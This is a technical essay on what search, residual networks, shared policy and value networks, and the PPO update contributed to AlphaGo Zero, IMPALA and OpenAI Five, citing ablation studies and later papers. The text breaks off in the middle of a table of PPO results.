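Search raised the Elo rating of AlphaGo Zero's 40-block network from 3,055 to 5,185. The program earned the lower rating by playing the move the network gave the highest probability, without search, and the higher one by using search at five seconds a move.

A gap of 2,130 points implies that the network alone would win about one game in 200,000. That estimate extrapolates from games among players of intermediate strength, but the difference is clearly very large. Without search, the network was slightly weaker than AlphaGo Fan (rated 3,144) and much weaker than AlphaGo Lee (3,739), the version that beat Lee Sedol. So AlphaGo Zero needed search during matches to be superhuman.

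These figures don't measure the value of search during training. Both players used the same network, which had learned from millions of games played with search, so the rating of 3,055 already includes whatever that training contributed. We can't tell from this comparison whether a network trained without search would have reached 1,000 or 3,000.

### What search adds during training

Measuring this requires training at least two agents, one with search and one without. For Hex, Anthony and colleagues took a network that could already imitate plain MCTS and continued training it with either Expert Iteration or REINFORCE, a simple method that makes the moves of won games more likely. Averaged over five runs each, Expert Iteration learned faster and produced stronger networks for the same number of network evaluations. The comparison somewhat favours Expert Iteration, because its searches also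 used random playouts, which aren't counted as network evaluations. REINFORCE is also a weaker baseline than later methods such as PPO.

*Policy Gradient Search* (Anthony, Nishihara and colleagues, 2019) tested how much the type of search matters by running the same training loop for Hex with three kinds of search. One was MCTS. The simplest followed the network's probabilities after the first move and did not adapt during the search. The third, policy gradient search, adapted part of the network during each search instead of building a tree. When all three started from the same network, the differences were modest. Policy gradient search was about 65 Elo points stronger than the simplest search, and MCTS was about 20 points stronger than policy gradient search.

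These differences grew when each kind of search trained its own network. The network trained with MCTS was clearly the strongest when the networks were compared without search, so the advantage had to come from training. Each round of training built on the previous one, so a slightly better search led to a much better network. This is good evidence that search quality matters during training, although it comes from a small board game.

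Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, tested three uses of search in MuZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo Zero. Search can produce the training targets, choose the moves in training games, and choose the moves when the finished agent plays. The researchers switched these uses on and off in eight tasks, including Go on a 9-by-9 board. In their scores, 0 is an untrained agent and 100 is the full system.

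| Deep search used for | 9-by-9 Go | Median of eight tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Training targets only | 48.8 | 68.5 |
| Moves in training only | 34.5 | 66.7 |
| Targets and moves in training | 55.5 | 90.3 |
| Everything, including final play | 100 | 100 |

On most tasks, search was useful mainly during training, and the finished agent performed almost as well without it. In Go, however, the full agent won 72% of its games against Pachi, a program of strong amateur level, but only 40% without search. During training, search helped more in Go by providing better targets than by choosing better moves.

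The table doesn't include an agent with no search at all. The closest version looked one step ahead to compute its targets and played directly from its policy. Its median score across the tasks was 46.7, but Hamrick and colleagues give no separate figure for Go. In Go, a tree limited to two moves gave reasonable results, and deeper trees did better. The small board and short training also make it risky to apply these percentages to AlphaGo Zero.

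The closest equivalent to AlphaGo Zero without search is QZero, which Liu and Wang presented in January 2026 in *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay*. QZero was trained on the full 19-by-19 board with no search at any stage. Its network estimates the value of every possible move, and training adjusts each estimate towards the estimated value of the position that follows. After five months of training on seven graphics cards, QZero reached 5 dan on an online Go platform, which Liu and Wang equate to an Elo rating of 2,000 to 2,100.

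Liu and Wang call QZero's result comparable to AlphaGo, but they compare it with the first AlphaGo's policy network playing without search, which was rated about 2,200. AlphaGo Zero's network alone was about 1,000 points stronger than QZero. That gap can't all be due to search, because the rated version of AlphaGo Zero had a network twice as deep and far more hardware, and QZero was still improving when it was tested. The ratings also come from different groups of opponents.

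QZero shows that a program can learn Go to a strong amateur level from self-play without search. But three early attempts failed because the network's outputs collapsed to a single value. Training worked only after Liu and Wang added an initial training phase in which the network learned from the final results of games. AlphaGo Zero's value function learned from final results throughout training.

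Given these experiments, search during training very likely made AlphaGo Zero's network stronger. The size of the effect is unknown because DeepMind did not report retraining the system without search.

It is also unclear how much search each move needed. Go has up to 362 possible moves per turn, including passing, so a search with only 20 simulations would never visit most of them. The training data would give the unvisited moves a probability of zero, even if one of them was the best. *Evaluating Game Difficulty in Tetris Block Puzzle* (2026) notes that AlphaZero, the version of AlphaGo Zero that also plays chess and shogi, therefore has no guarantee of improving its policy when simulations are few.

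A later variant, Gumbel AlphaZero, fixes this by drawing a limited set of candidate moves, repeatedly discarding the weaker ones, and training the network on estimated values instead of visit counts. According to *MiniZero* (2023), methods of this kind perform comparably using only a few simulations, though more still help. MiniZero's own schedule starts training with 2 simulations per move and ends with 200, for the same total as a constant 16 per move. AlphaGo Zero therefore needed 1,600 simulations per move partly because it used an early version of the algorithm. Researchers are still studying how best to improve a policy by search, and *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement* (2026) compares six agents on this in chess and 9-by-9 Go.

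### Noise and tuned constants

AlphaGo Zero's search also has some small parts that summaries of the algorithm usually leave out. One of them prevents training from reinforcing the network's mistakes. Without it, if the network gives a good move a probability near zero, the search may never try that move. The move's visit count then stays at zero, and training on that count keeps its probability near zero.

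To avoid this, DeepMind mixed random noise into the priors at the root:

P = 0.75 p + 0.25 η

Here p is the network's probability and η is a random share of the noise, drawn so that a few moves get most of it. If a move with a probability of 0.001 receives 40% of the noise, its prior rises to about 0.10, enough for the search to examine it. If the move is bad, its average value falls and the search soon stops selecting it.

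The right amount of noise depends on the game. The parameter that controls how widely the noise spreads was 0.03 in AlphaGo Zero, 0.12 in the 2019 Hex experiments and 0.25 in Hamrick and colleagues' version of 9-by-9 Go. Other systems don't need noise. Expert Iteration's selection rule, for example, tries every move at the root at least once, which has much the same effect.

DeepMind set the search constants, such as c in the selection rule, by Gaussian-process optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the settings tried so far and uses it to pick promising settings to try next. DeepMind tuned the constants to maximise the program's playing strength with a network from a preliminary training run. Before the 40-day run, it tuned them again with the network from the three-day run.

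This tuning is a general procedure and needs no human understanding of Go, but the resulting values suit one game and one kind of network. The tuning also needed at least one training run before the published ones. A team that copied the algorithm from the paper would have to repeat this work or accept worse settings. Silver and colleagues did not report how much strength the noise or the tuning added.

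### The rules as a simulator

To look ahead, the search needs a way to determine the position each move leads to. DeepMind gave AlphaGo Zero the exact rules of Go, and the program used them to find the legal moves, compute the resulting positions and score finished games. A computer can apply these rules quickly and perfectly, but many real problems have no simulator that fast and accurate, which seriously limits where the algorithm can be used.

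MuZero removed this limit by learning a model of the game. According to Hamrick and colleagues, the model has three parts:

- An encoder turns the observed position into a list of numbers, called a hidden state.
- A dynamics function takes a hidden state and a move, and outputs the next hidden state and a predicted reward.
- A prediction function takes a hidden state and outputs move probabilities and a value.

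The search runs much as before, except that the dynamics function replaces the rules. To train the model, the program runs it through the moves played in a short stretch of a real game. At each step it compares the model's predictions with the actual reward, the probabilities from the search and a value based on later results. The hidden state only has to contain whatever helps to predict these three things, so it need not look like a board. When Hamrick and colleagues also trained the model to reproduce its observations on some tasks, the model became slightly more accurate but the agents behaved much the same.

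Silver said in an interview with Communications of the ACM, *Playing With, and Against, Computers*, that MuZero became superhuman in chess, Go and shogi "just as quickly" without being told the rules. It also beat earlier results in Atari games, where DeepMind had previously used methods without look-ahead. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly presents not needing a perfect simulator as MuZero's main advance over AlphaZero.

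MuZero still has to play the real game during training to get the actual rewards, but unlike AlphaGo Zero, it doesn't need a way to try a move, see the exact result and take it back. AlphaGo Zero's approach therefore proved more general than its first version. That improvement came from another new algorithm, and more compute alone would not have provided it.

### Whether search counts as built-in knowledge

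DeepMind said that AlphaGo Zero had learned "tabula rasa", from a blank slate. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus disputed this in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018). DeepMind's programmers built tree search into AlphaGo Zero rather than leaving it to discover the method by playing Go. They also built in the rules, the use of board symmetries and a network design suited to patterns on a grid.

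Marcus compared AlphaGo Zero with DeepMind's earlier Atari agent, which had no built-in rules and no tree search. He assumed that the Atari agent could not have mastered Go without changes, and suspected that DeepMind had tried it on Go and not reported the failure. He inferred that AlphaGo Zero owed part of its success to its built-in rules and tree search. In his view, the system demonstrated "the power of building in the right stuff to begin with."

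Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* takes the opposing view, counting search as a general method. The MCTS procedure contains no human knowledge of Go, unlike a rule such as "protect the corners first", and it works in chess and Hex as well.

Marcus and Sutton partly disagree about what counts as built in. Marcus includes any algorithm present before learning starts, whether general or specific to one game. Sutton objects to building in human knowledge of a particular subject. Both could accept that people supplied the tree search and that AlphaGo Zero needed it. Their main dispute is about what researchers should do next. Marcus wanted them to build in more, and his list of ten candidates includes representations of objects and causality. Sutton expected general methods with more compute to overtake systems of that kind.

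Later systems provide evidence on two of Marcus's conjectures. He thought that a single system for Atari and board games would probably need more built-in machinery than a system for either alone. MuZero handles both. It has less built-in knowledge of each board game than AlphaGo Zero, because it isn't given the rules for its look-ahead, but its learned model is extra general machinery. This fits Sutton's view somewhat better than Marcus's.

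Marcus also conjectured that the Atari agent could not reach top-level Go unaltered. QZero, which belongs to the same family of methods as that agent, learned to play Go well, so search is less essential than Marcus suggested. But QZero needed several changes to the method and is still far weaker than AlphaGo Zero, so his conjecture about the highest level of play has not been refuted so far.

### Chess without explicit search

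Since 2024, several networks have played very strong chess without looking ahead. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a 270-million-parameter transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, to judge positions and moves. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives the network's rating as 2,895 in fast games on the website Lichess, which is grandmaster level. Ruoss and colleagues claim that level only for games against humans.

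This doesn't necessarily mean that search was unnecessary, because the network's training labels came from Stockfish 16, a leading chess engine that searches. In *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), Monroe and Chalmers describe the work as distilling a search-based algorithm into a network. When Stockfish labelled the positions, it did in advance the computation that other programs do during a game. Ruoss and colleagues likewise presented their project as a test of whether a network can approximate a complex search algorithm. Their network did not fully match Stockfish, and they left open whether a larger one would.

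A later paper, *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025), has the same limitation. It also trained a network that plays without search, this time using Stockfish 17 as the source of correct answers.

Leela Chess Zero, an open-source project based on AlphaZero, learns from self-play. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) studied one of its networks, BT4, and reports that it plays at grandmaster level from its policy alone. In the study's own test against a human, however, BT4 won 5–0 against a player rated above 2,100, which is well below grandmaster strength. BT4 didn't need Stockfish as a teacher, but its training followed AlphaZero's method, which uses tree search in the self-play games.

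Ruoss and colleagues acknowledge that Leela's networks are stronger than theirs when neither uses search. This suggests that learning from self-play with search can work better than learning from a fixed engine, although Leela's developers also adapted their networks specifically to chess. These networks are good evidence that a program can play without search once it has learned from search. QZero, which plays Go at a strong amateur level, comes much closer to testing whether a program can learn without search at any stage.

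## Residual networks and the shared policy and value network

AlphaGo Zero's search uses a network to propose moves and evaluate positions. After AlphaGo Lee, DeepMind built this network from residual blocks and used a single network for both policy and value. IMPALA's best agents also used residual blocks. OpenAI Five had most of its parameters in a single LSTM layer, so it did not depend on great depth.

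### How a residual block works

In a plain network, each layer computes a new set of numbers from the output of the layer before. In a residual block, a few layers compute a correction, and the block adds this correction to its own input:

output = x + F(x)

Here x is the list of numbers entering the block, and F(x) is the correction that its layers, usually two, compute. If one of the numbers is 3.0 and the ideal output is 3.1, the layers only have to learn the difference of 0.1. If no correction helps, training can push F(x) towards zero, and the input passes through unchanged.

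The idea came from image recognition, where researchers had found that very deep networks did worse than shallower ones. In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) showed that a plain network of 56 layers made more errors than one of 20 layers, even on the training images. Overfitting could not be the cause, because it reduces errors on those images. In principle the deeper network could match the shallower one if its extra layers copied their input, but training did not find a solution that good. He and colleagues suspected that ordinary layers have trouble learning to copy their input, which a residual block does by default.

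They tested this on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. The table shows the percentage of images for which the category the network scored highest was wrong.

| Layers | Plain network | Residual network |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 27.94% | 27.88% |
| 34 | 28.54% | 25.03% |

The addition needs no extra parameters and almost no computation, so each row compares two networks of the same size that need nearly the same computation. At 18 layers, the addition made almost no difference. Going to 34 layers made the plain network slightly worse and the residual network clearly better. Residual blocks therefore help mainly by making greater depth useful.

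A common explanation is that gradients, the signals used to adjust each layer, shrink in deep plain networks. A gradient travels backwards from the output, and each layer multiplies it by some factor. If every factor is 0.8, about 0.02% of the gradient is left after 39 layers. In a residual block the factor is 1 plus a term from the correction, so the gradient can travel back along the shortcut without shrinking. But He and colleagues doubted that this explained their own results, because batch normalisation already kept the gradients in their plain networks at a healthy size. They conjectured that very deep plain networks learn, but extremely slowly.

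Their paper appeared in December 2015, 16 months before DeepMind submitted the AlphaGo Zero paper. Silver and colleagues state that they based their network on the state of the art in image recognition. Residual blocks were an existing general method, though recent and new to Go. Tristan Cazenave, a computer-Go researcher, applied a different variant to Go at about the same time. His network, which only learned to predict moves from examples, reached amateur dan level (the range of strong amateurs).

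### AlphaGo Zero's network

AlphaGo Zero's network receives 17 grids of 19 by 19 points. Eight show the current player's stones now and at the seven previous steps, eight show the opponent's, and one shows whose turn it is. The first layer is an ordinary convolution. The smaller network then has 19 residual blocks and the larger one has 39, each with two convolutional layers. That makes 39 or 79 layers, compared with 12 in AlphaGo Lee's networks.

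Adding convolutional layers lets a network combine information from points further apart on a Go board. Each filter covers 3 by 3 points, so a layer can carry information only one point further in any direction, and it takes 18 layers to connect opposite edges of the board. A stack of 12 can't do this, although the network's final layers do combine information from the whole board. This might matter for ladders, which can run right across the board. Even so, AlphaGo Zero learned them surprisingly late in training.

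At the end of the stack, the network splits into two small branches, one for the move probabilities and one for the value. The two branches share all the earlier layers, whereas AlphaGo Lee had two separate networks.

Earlier reinforcement learning systems had shared layers in this way. IMPALA's smaller network, which also feeds both the policy and the value, was modelled on one from 2016.

### The comparison of four networks

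To separate the effect of network design from that of the learning algorithm, Silver and colleagues tested all four combinations of plain or residual layers and separate or shared policy and value networks. The plain networks had 12 convolutional layers, and the residual ones used the 20-block design. All four were trained on the same games with the same loss function. DeepMind then combined each with AlphaGo Zero's search and had the programs play each other at five seconds per move.

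Residual networks raised playing strength by over 600 Elo points, and using a single network for both policy and value raised it by around another 600. If the gains add up to 1,200 points, a program with AlphaGo Lee's network design would win about one game in 1,000 against a program with AlphaGo Zero's design, when both use the same search and training data.

The first gain of 600 points is best read as the combined effect of the shortcuts and the depth they make usable, because the residual networks were also more than three times as deep as the plain ones. DeepMind did not report results for a plain network of 39 layers or a residual one of 12. The ImageNet results suggest that the 12-layer residual network would have gained little and that the 39-layer plain one would have made poor use of its depth. The 600 points already include the loss from running fewer simulations, since a deeper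 network takes longer to evaluate each position.

Sharing one network between policy and value speeds up the search. The program evaluates one large network per position instead of two, so it can run more simulations in five seconds. Silver and colleagues thought this partly explained the improvement, but they gave more weight to the fact that the network has to find features of the position that are useful for both tasks, which helps it generalise.

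This second reason makes sense because all the positions from one game in the training data have the same result, while each has its own search probabilities. A network trained only on results can memorise which game a position came from instead of learning who is ahead. DeepMind had already seen this problem with an earlier 12-layer value network, which had a mean squared error of 0.19 on the human games it was trained on and 0.37 on new ones. For the shared residual network, the corresponding errors were 0.177 and 0.185. Sharing doesn't explain all of this improvement, because the network was also deeper and DeepMind had reduced the weight of the value term in its loss to 0.01.

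Sharing one network between policy and value made the program much stronger, although it slightly reduced the network's accuracy at predicting human professionals' moves. This shows that predicting human moves is a poor measure of playing strength.

### What the fixed set of games leaves out

All four networks learned from the last 2 million games of an earlier AlphaGo Zero run. Using the same data makes the comparison fair, but a very strong program had already played those games. In real training, the network must help produce the games it learns from, starting from random moves. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether self-play from scratch would have failed with AlphaGo Lee's network or only progressed more slowly.

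The gap could well have been larger in self-play, where small differences can grow from one round of training to the next, as they did in the Hex experiments with different kinds of search. But a smaller network is faster, so the same hardware could have generated more games.

In *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025) trained a deep and a shallow network on the same experience from simulated robotics tasks, which a third network collected. The deep learner did much better than the shallow one when the collector was deep, but both did badly when the collector was shallow, because the experience covered too little of the environment. DeepMind's comparison resembles the case with the deep collector, since it measures how well each network learns from good data but not how the network affects the data. The analogy is loose, because AlphaGo Zero's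 search also helps it explore.

Later work on Go found better designs than DeepMind's. Cazenave (2020), in *Mobile Networks for Computer Go*, tested a type of network designed for phones, whose convolutions need less computation. With a fixed time per move, these networks beat residual networks that had many more parameters. *Improving Model and Search for Computer Go* (2021) included residual networks with the same number of blocks and filters as AlphaGo Zero's. These residual networks won only 23% to 38% of their games in the paper's tournaments and finished far behind the best mobile networks. The mobile networks also have shortcuts, so they kept the residual idea but used it more efficiently than DeepMind did.

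### IMPALA's shallow and deep networks

For the 3D tasks of DMLab-30, Espeholt and colleagues trained IMPALA with two networks: a shallow one with 2 convolutional layers and 1.2 million parameters, and a deep residual one with 15 convolutional layers and 1.6 million parameters. The shallow network scored 37.1% and the deep one 46.5%, and the deep network was ahead throughout training.

A3C, the older method, scored only 23.8% with the deep network, well below IMPALA with the shallow one. The network design therefore can't explain IMPALA's lead on these tasks. Other differences must, such as the V-trace correction and the faster training system. The comparison lacks a score for A3C with the shallow network.

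The Atari results include all four. Each agent trained on a single game, and the scores are percentages of human performance across the 57 games.

| | Shallow | Deep | Deep ÷ shallow |
|---|---|---|---|
| A3C, mean | 285.9% | 503.6% | 1.76 |
| IMPALA, mean | 466.4% | 957.6% | 2.05 |
| A3C, median | 54.9% | 117.9% | 2.15 |
| IMPALA, median | 93.2% | 191.8% | 2.06 |

Judging by the mean scores, the deep network and IMPALA each helped more when combined with the other. The deep network multiplied A3C's score by 1.76 and IMPALA's by 2.05. Switching from A3C to IMPALA multiplied the score by 1.63 with the shallow network and by 1.90 with the deep one.

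The medians don't show this pattern. The deep network roughly doubled the median score under both methods, by a slightly larger factor under A3C. IMPALA's extra benefit in the means may therefore come from a few games with very high scores. Espeholt and colleagues write in their introduction that IMPALA can make better use of deeper networks than A3C. The Atari medians support this only if the gain is measured in percentage points (99 for IMPALA, 63 for A3C) rather than as a ratio.

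In the Atari table, A3C with the deep network beat IMPALA with the shallow one, with median scores of 117.9% and 93.2%, the reverse of their order on DMLab-30. Network design mattered more than the rest of the system on Atari and less on the 3D tasks. As with AlphaGo Zero, depth and shortcuts changed together, so neither set of results isolates the effect of the residual block.

### Why deep networks often fail in reinforcement learning

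Residual blocks made networks of 100 layers practical in image recognition, but most reinforcement-learning agents still used small networks. Wang and colleagues put the usual depth at 2 to 5 layers for tasks in which the agent reads the state directly. Simply enlarging the network often makes an agent worse. According to *Module-Specific Training Strategies for Effective Network Scaling in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), many neurons in the larger network become inactive, its features become less varied, its parameter values grow without limit, and updates from different examples interfere with each other.

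One cause is that the training data keep changing. As the policy improves, it reaches new situations, and the value targets change too. Creus Castanyer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Gradients for Stable Learning at Scale in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, imitated this in an image-recognition task by reshuffling the correct labels from time to time. Shallow and deep plain networks both learned well when the labels stayed fixed. After each reshuffle, the shallow networks partly recovered, but the deep ones collapsed and their gradients shrank. The same happened with deeper networks on Atari games. So vanishing gradients, which He and colleagues had thought an unlikely explanation in image recognition, may be an obstacle when the targets change.

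Creus Castanyer and colleagues used two remedies that left the update rules unchanged. They sent the output of the network's image-processing part directly to every later layer, because an ordinary shortcut spans only a layer or two. They also switched to an optimiser that takes the curvature of the loss into account. Together these improved the results of a recent value-learning method in 90% of the 57 Atari games, with a median gain of 83%. With PPO, the update rule behind OpenAI Five, they improved results in 84% of the games, with a median gain of 31%.

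Residual blocks alone are not always enough. SimBa, a 2024 design with both residual blocks and normalisation, still performed worse in these experiments as its networks grew, until the researchers changed the optimiser. *Mind the GAP! The Challenges of Scale in Pixel-based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) attributes the problem to the layer that follows the image-processing part of the network, and adding four residual blocks before that layer improved performance dramatically. *Network Sparsity Unlocks the Scaling Potential of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues for leaving out many of the network's connections.

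Wang and colleagues got the most striking results with depth, using contrastive reinforcement learning. In this method, an agent practises reaching goals while its critic learns to identify which future states belong to the same attempt as a given action. In one task, a simulated humanoid has to reach a target and stay there. The humanoid spent about 13 of 1,000 time steps near the target with a 4-layer network, and 649 with a 64-layer one. Performance often improved in jumps. In a maze task, a network of 256 layers learned to vault over a wall, and performance was still improving at 1,024 layers.

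These gains required the combination of residual connections, layer normalisation (which rescales the signals within each layer) and a smooth activation function. They also depended on the learning algorithm, since standard methods based on value targets gained nothing beyond 4 layers. Even the contrastive method gained little when trained on a fixed set of recorded data, and in two of three environments it became much worse.

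This may help explain how DeepMind could train 79 layers in 2017. AlphaGo Zero's training was ordinary supervised learning, and its value targets were game results instead of the network's own estimates, which removes one source of instability. Wang and colleagues also suggest that classification-based losses may scale better, and AlphaGo Zero's policy loss is one of these. If this is right, the search improved the training targets and also made a very deep network easier to train. Nobody has tested this explanation on AlphaGo Zero.

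The problem remained open in 2026. *Low-Rank Adaptation for Critic Learning in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still calls scaling "far more delicate" in reinforcement learning than in supervised learning. *Temporal Difference Learning with Constrained Initial Representations* (2026) describes skip connections as less explored in reinforcement learning, and uses them to build deeper and wider critics. *ANCRe* (2026) rearranged the shortcuts in a 16-layer network, which then matched or beat a standard 64-layer residual network in the setting that Wang and colleagues had used, so standard residual networks apparently waste much of their depth.

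### Whether depth is scale or method

People who attribute progress to compute can count a deeper network as part of scale, since every added layer requires more computation. The history of Go programs gives this view some support. *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2014), which Sutskever and Silver wrote with two colleagues, describes a plain network with 12 hidden layers trained to predict professional moves, and reports a "qualitative jump in performance" from greater depth and size. On this view, AlphaGo Zero continued a trend from 12 layers to 39 and then 79, and residual blocks were a technical fix that kept the trend going.

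Deeper networks needed shortcut connections to produce better results. On ImageNet, adding layers to a plain network used more compute and made the result worse. Adding shortcuts improved the result with almost no extra compute. Researchers normally call an improvement at equal compute a better method, so it is more accurate to count the shortcuts as method and the extra layers as scale. The Go and IMPALA experiments measured only the combined effect of the two.

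A network's size is also a poor guide to what depth contributes. IMPALA's deep network had only a third more parameters than the shallow one, though it needed considerably more computation per frame. In the humanoid task, doubling the depth from 4 to 8 layers helped more than making the layers eight times as wide. Two teams with the same compute could get very different results depending on how they divided it between depth and width.

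Sharing one network between policy and value is an easier case. It can't be a form of scale, because it roughly halves the computation needed to evaluate a position and still made AlphaGo Zero about 600 Elo points stronger. DeepMind invented neither this change nor the residual block, and both work outside Go. They fit the claim that existing algorithms were enough, but not the claim that the builders added only compute, since more hardware for AlphaGo Lee's network would not have provided either improvement.

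## The PPO update in OpenAI Five

OpenAI Five is the strongest case for the claim that existing algorithms were enough. Its update rule was PPO, which *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) had introduced and tested on simulated robots and Atari games. Nothing in PPO's formula is specific to Dota 2. The same formula was used to train a simulated robot to walk and a team that beat the world champions, so at least the update rule was standard.

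### How the clipped objective works

Actor-critic methods make an action more or less likely according to its advantage, A, which is how much better it turned out than the value function predicted. In the basic version, the program makes one update from each batch of experience, then discards the batch. Repeating the update would get more from the same data, but Schulman and colleagues found that this often changes the policy far too much. The data come from games that the old policy played, so they become less reliable for further updates as the new policy grows more different from the old one.

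PPO measures this movement with the probability ratio:

ρ = (probability of the action under the current policy) / (probability under the policy that generated the data)

If training has raised an action's probability from 20% to 30%, its ratio is 1.5. PPO then maximises the average, over all actions in the data, of

min( ρ·A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A )

The clip function replaces a ratio outside the permitted range with the nearest limit. OpenAI Five used ε = 0.2, so the range was 0.8 to 1.2.

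If a good action has an advantage of 2, the objective rises from 2 to 2.4 as the action's probability ratio rises from 1 to 1.2. At a ratio of 1.5, the unclipped term is 3.0 but the clipped term is still 2.4, and the objective uses the smaller one. Making the action even more likely doesn't increase the objective, so the action contributes no further gradient to the policy update.

| Advantage | Ratio | ρ·A | Clipped term | Objective | Push on the action |
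|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | 1.1 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 | More likely |
| +2 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 2.4 | None |
| +2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 1.0 | More likely |
| −2 | 0.5 | −1.0 | −1.6 | −1.6 | None |
| −2 | 1.5 | −3.0 | −2.4 | −3.0 | Less likely |

The third and fifth rows show why the formula takes a minimum. In both, the policy has made a good action less likely or a bad one more likely, and the minimum keeps PPO from clipping the gradient that corrects this.

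The idea of limiting each change to the policy predates PPO. Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), from 2015, maximises the same unclipped term under an explicit limit on the average change in action probabilities. Enforcing that limit takes a lot of computation, which PPO avoids with a few lines of code.

PPO was not clearly the best method available in 2017. Schulman and colleagues compared it with two other actor-critic methods, A2C and ACER, on 49 Atari games. PPO scored best in 30 games when scores were averaged over all of training, a measure that favours fast learners. But over the last 100 episodes, ACER led in 28 games and PPO in 19. PPO's main advantage over ACER was that it was much simpler.

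### Estimating the advantage

PPO needs an advantage for every action, but a game of Dota 2 lasts about 20,000 decisions, and the result says little about any one of them. The quickest estimate looks only one step ahead, using the same difference that corrected the board values in tic-tac-toe:

δ = reward + γ·V(next situation) − V(current situation)

This estimate has little noise, but it is wrong whenever the value function V is wrong. At the other extreme, the program could add up all the rewards until the end of the game. This sum relies much less on V, but it mixes the effect of one action with the effects of thousands of later events.

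Generalised advantage estimation (GAE), another method from 2015, blends the two by adding up the one-step surprises with shrinking weights:

A = δ₀ + (γλ)·δ₁ + (γλ)²·δ₂ + …

Suppose γ is almost 1, there are no immediate rewards, and the estimated value goes from 0.50 to 0.60, then to 0.58 and 0.70. The surprises are 0.10, −0.02 and 0.12. With λ = 0.95, the first action's advantage over these three steps is 0.10 − 0.019 + 0.108, or about 0.19.

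With this λ, the weights fall to about 36% after 20 steps, which is less than three seconds of Dota 2. Later events therefore affect the credit an action gets mostly through the value function. If taking a tower tends to win the game ten minutes later, the value function must learn to rate the situation higher as soon as the tower falls. OpenAI also trained the LSTM, the network's memory, by backpropagating through only 16 steps at a time, or about two seconds.

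### What OpenAI kept and what it changed

The core settings in Berner and colleagues are close to the published ones:

| Setting | PPO paper | OpenAI Five |
|---|---|---|
| Clipping range ε | 0.2 on robotics tasks; from 0.1 down to 0 on Atari | 0.2 |
| λ in GAE | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Optimiser | Adam | Adam |
| Entropy bonus | 0.01 on Atari | 0.01, later 0.001 |
| Discount factor γ | 0.99 | About 0.998, later 0.9998 |
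| Passes over each piece of data | 3 to 15 | About 1 |
| Time steps per gradient step | 64 to 4,096 | About 1 to 3 million |

The entropy bonus rewards the policy for varying its actions, which stops it from settling too early on one way of playing. In OpenAI's small-scale tests, a bonus of 0.01 worked best. Removing the bonus slowed early learning but did not prevent it, and larger bonuses made the actions too random.

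The number of passes is the most surprising difference, because Schulman and colleagues had designed PPO to allow many passes over the same data. OpenAI aimed for one because reusing data slowed learning. Clipping still had a purpose, because the network took 32 gradient steps between published versions, so the policy could drift away from the one that had played the games.

OpenAI also added a limit on each parameter's gradient, set at five times that gradient's usual size, so that one unusual batch could not change the parameter too much. OpenAI's public PPO code instead limits the combined size of all the gradients. Another addition was to divide the rewards by a running estimate of their standard deviation, which kept them on a steady scale as the agent improved.

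For the 20% of games against past versions, OpenAI picked opponents at random, favoring those with higher quality scores. Every ten iterations, it added the current agent to the pool with a score equal to the highest already there, and it lowered a version's score each time that version lost to the current agent. The agent therefore played old versions mainly when they could still beat it. OpenAI meant this to keep the agent from forgetting how to handle strategies that its latest copy no longer used, but Berner and colleagues published no comparison with pure self-play.

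None of these additions contains knowledge of Dota 2, and another team could apply them to a different game. OpenAI was less systematic in finding the right values. It changed settings during the run when progress stalled, kept the changes that seemed to help and reversed others. In the last days before the agent's two losses at The International, the team repeatedly adjusted the learning rate by hand, hoping for a late improvement. The team later called this kind of frantic search "designing skyscrapers".

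### Credit over several minutes

Researchers had expected games this long to need hierarchical methods. OpenAI tested directly how far ahead its ordinary update could work. It defined the agent's horizon as

H = T / (1 − γ)

where T is the game time per decision, 0.133 seconds. A reward one horizon away counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one. PPO's published γ of 0.99 would give a horizon of 13 seconds in Dota 2, so a reward six minutes later would count for practically nothing. OpenAI Five's horizon began at 60 seconds and ended at 840.

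OpenAI took a skilled agent trained with a horizon of 180 seconds and resumed training copies of it with longer horizons. One copy stayed at 180 seconds, to separate the effect of the horizon from that of extra training. The win rate against the starting version rose with the horizon, up to the longest tested, 6 to 12 minutes, though the gains diminished. With a horizon of 180 seconds, a reward six minutes away has a weight of 14%, compared with 61% with a horizon of 12 minutes. If PPO had been unable to connect actions with such distant rewards, the extra weight would have added mostly noise.

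This is direct evidence that Dota 2 didn't need a hierarchical method, but OpenAI didn't train one for comparison, so it doesn't show that one would have been worse. The horizon is also only a proxy for planning. It sets how much distant rewards count, but an agent may do better when trained with a long horizon without forming a twelve-minute plan, especially if it also receives rewards for intermediate events.

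The longest horizons were also unnecessary for reaching the final level of play. Rerun, the agent that OpenAI later trained from scratch, never used a horizon longer than 360 seconds and still won over 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five.

### The parts of PPO outside its formula

Calling PPO "standard" assumes that it works because of the published formula. Schulman and colleagues had some evidence for this from seven simulated robotics tasks. Scores were scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result on each task got 1. PPO averaged 0.82 with ε = 0.2 and −0.39 with no limit on the policy's movement. The average was negative because the unlimited version did far worse than random on one task.

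*Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) found that much of PPO's success came from refinements in OpenAI's public code that the PPO paper barely described or left out. There were nine of these, including scaling the rewards, normalising the observations and lowering the learning rate over time. Engstrom and colleagues trained PPO and the older TRPO with and without refinements of this kind, averaging each score over at least 80 agents. They also tested a version of PPO with refinements but no clipping.

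| Method | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with refinements | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
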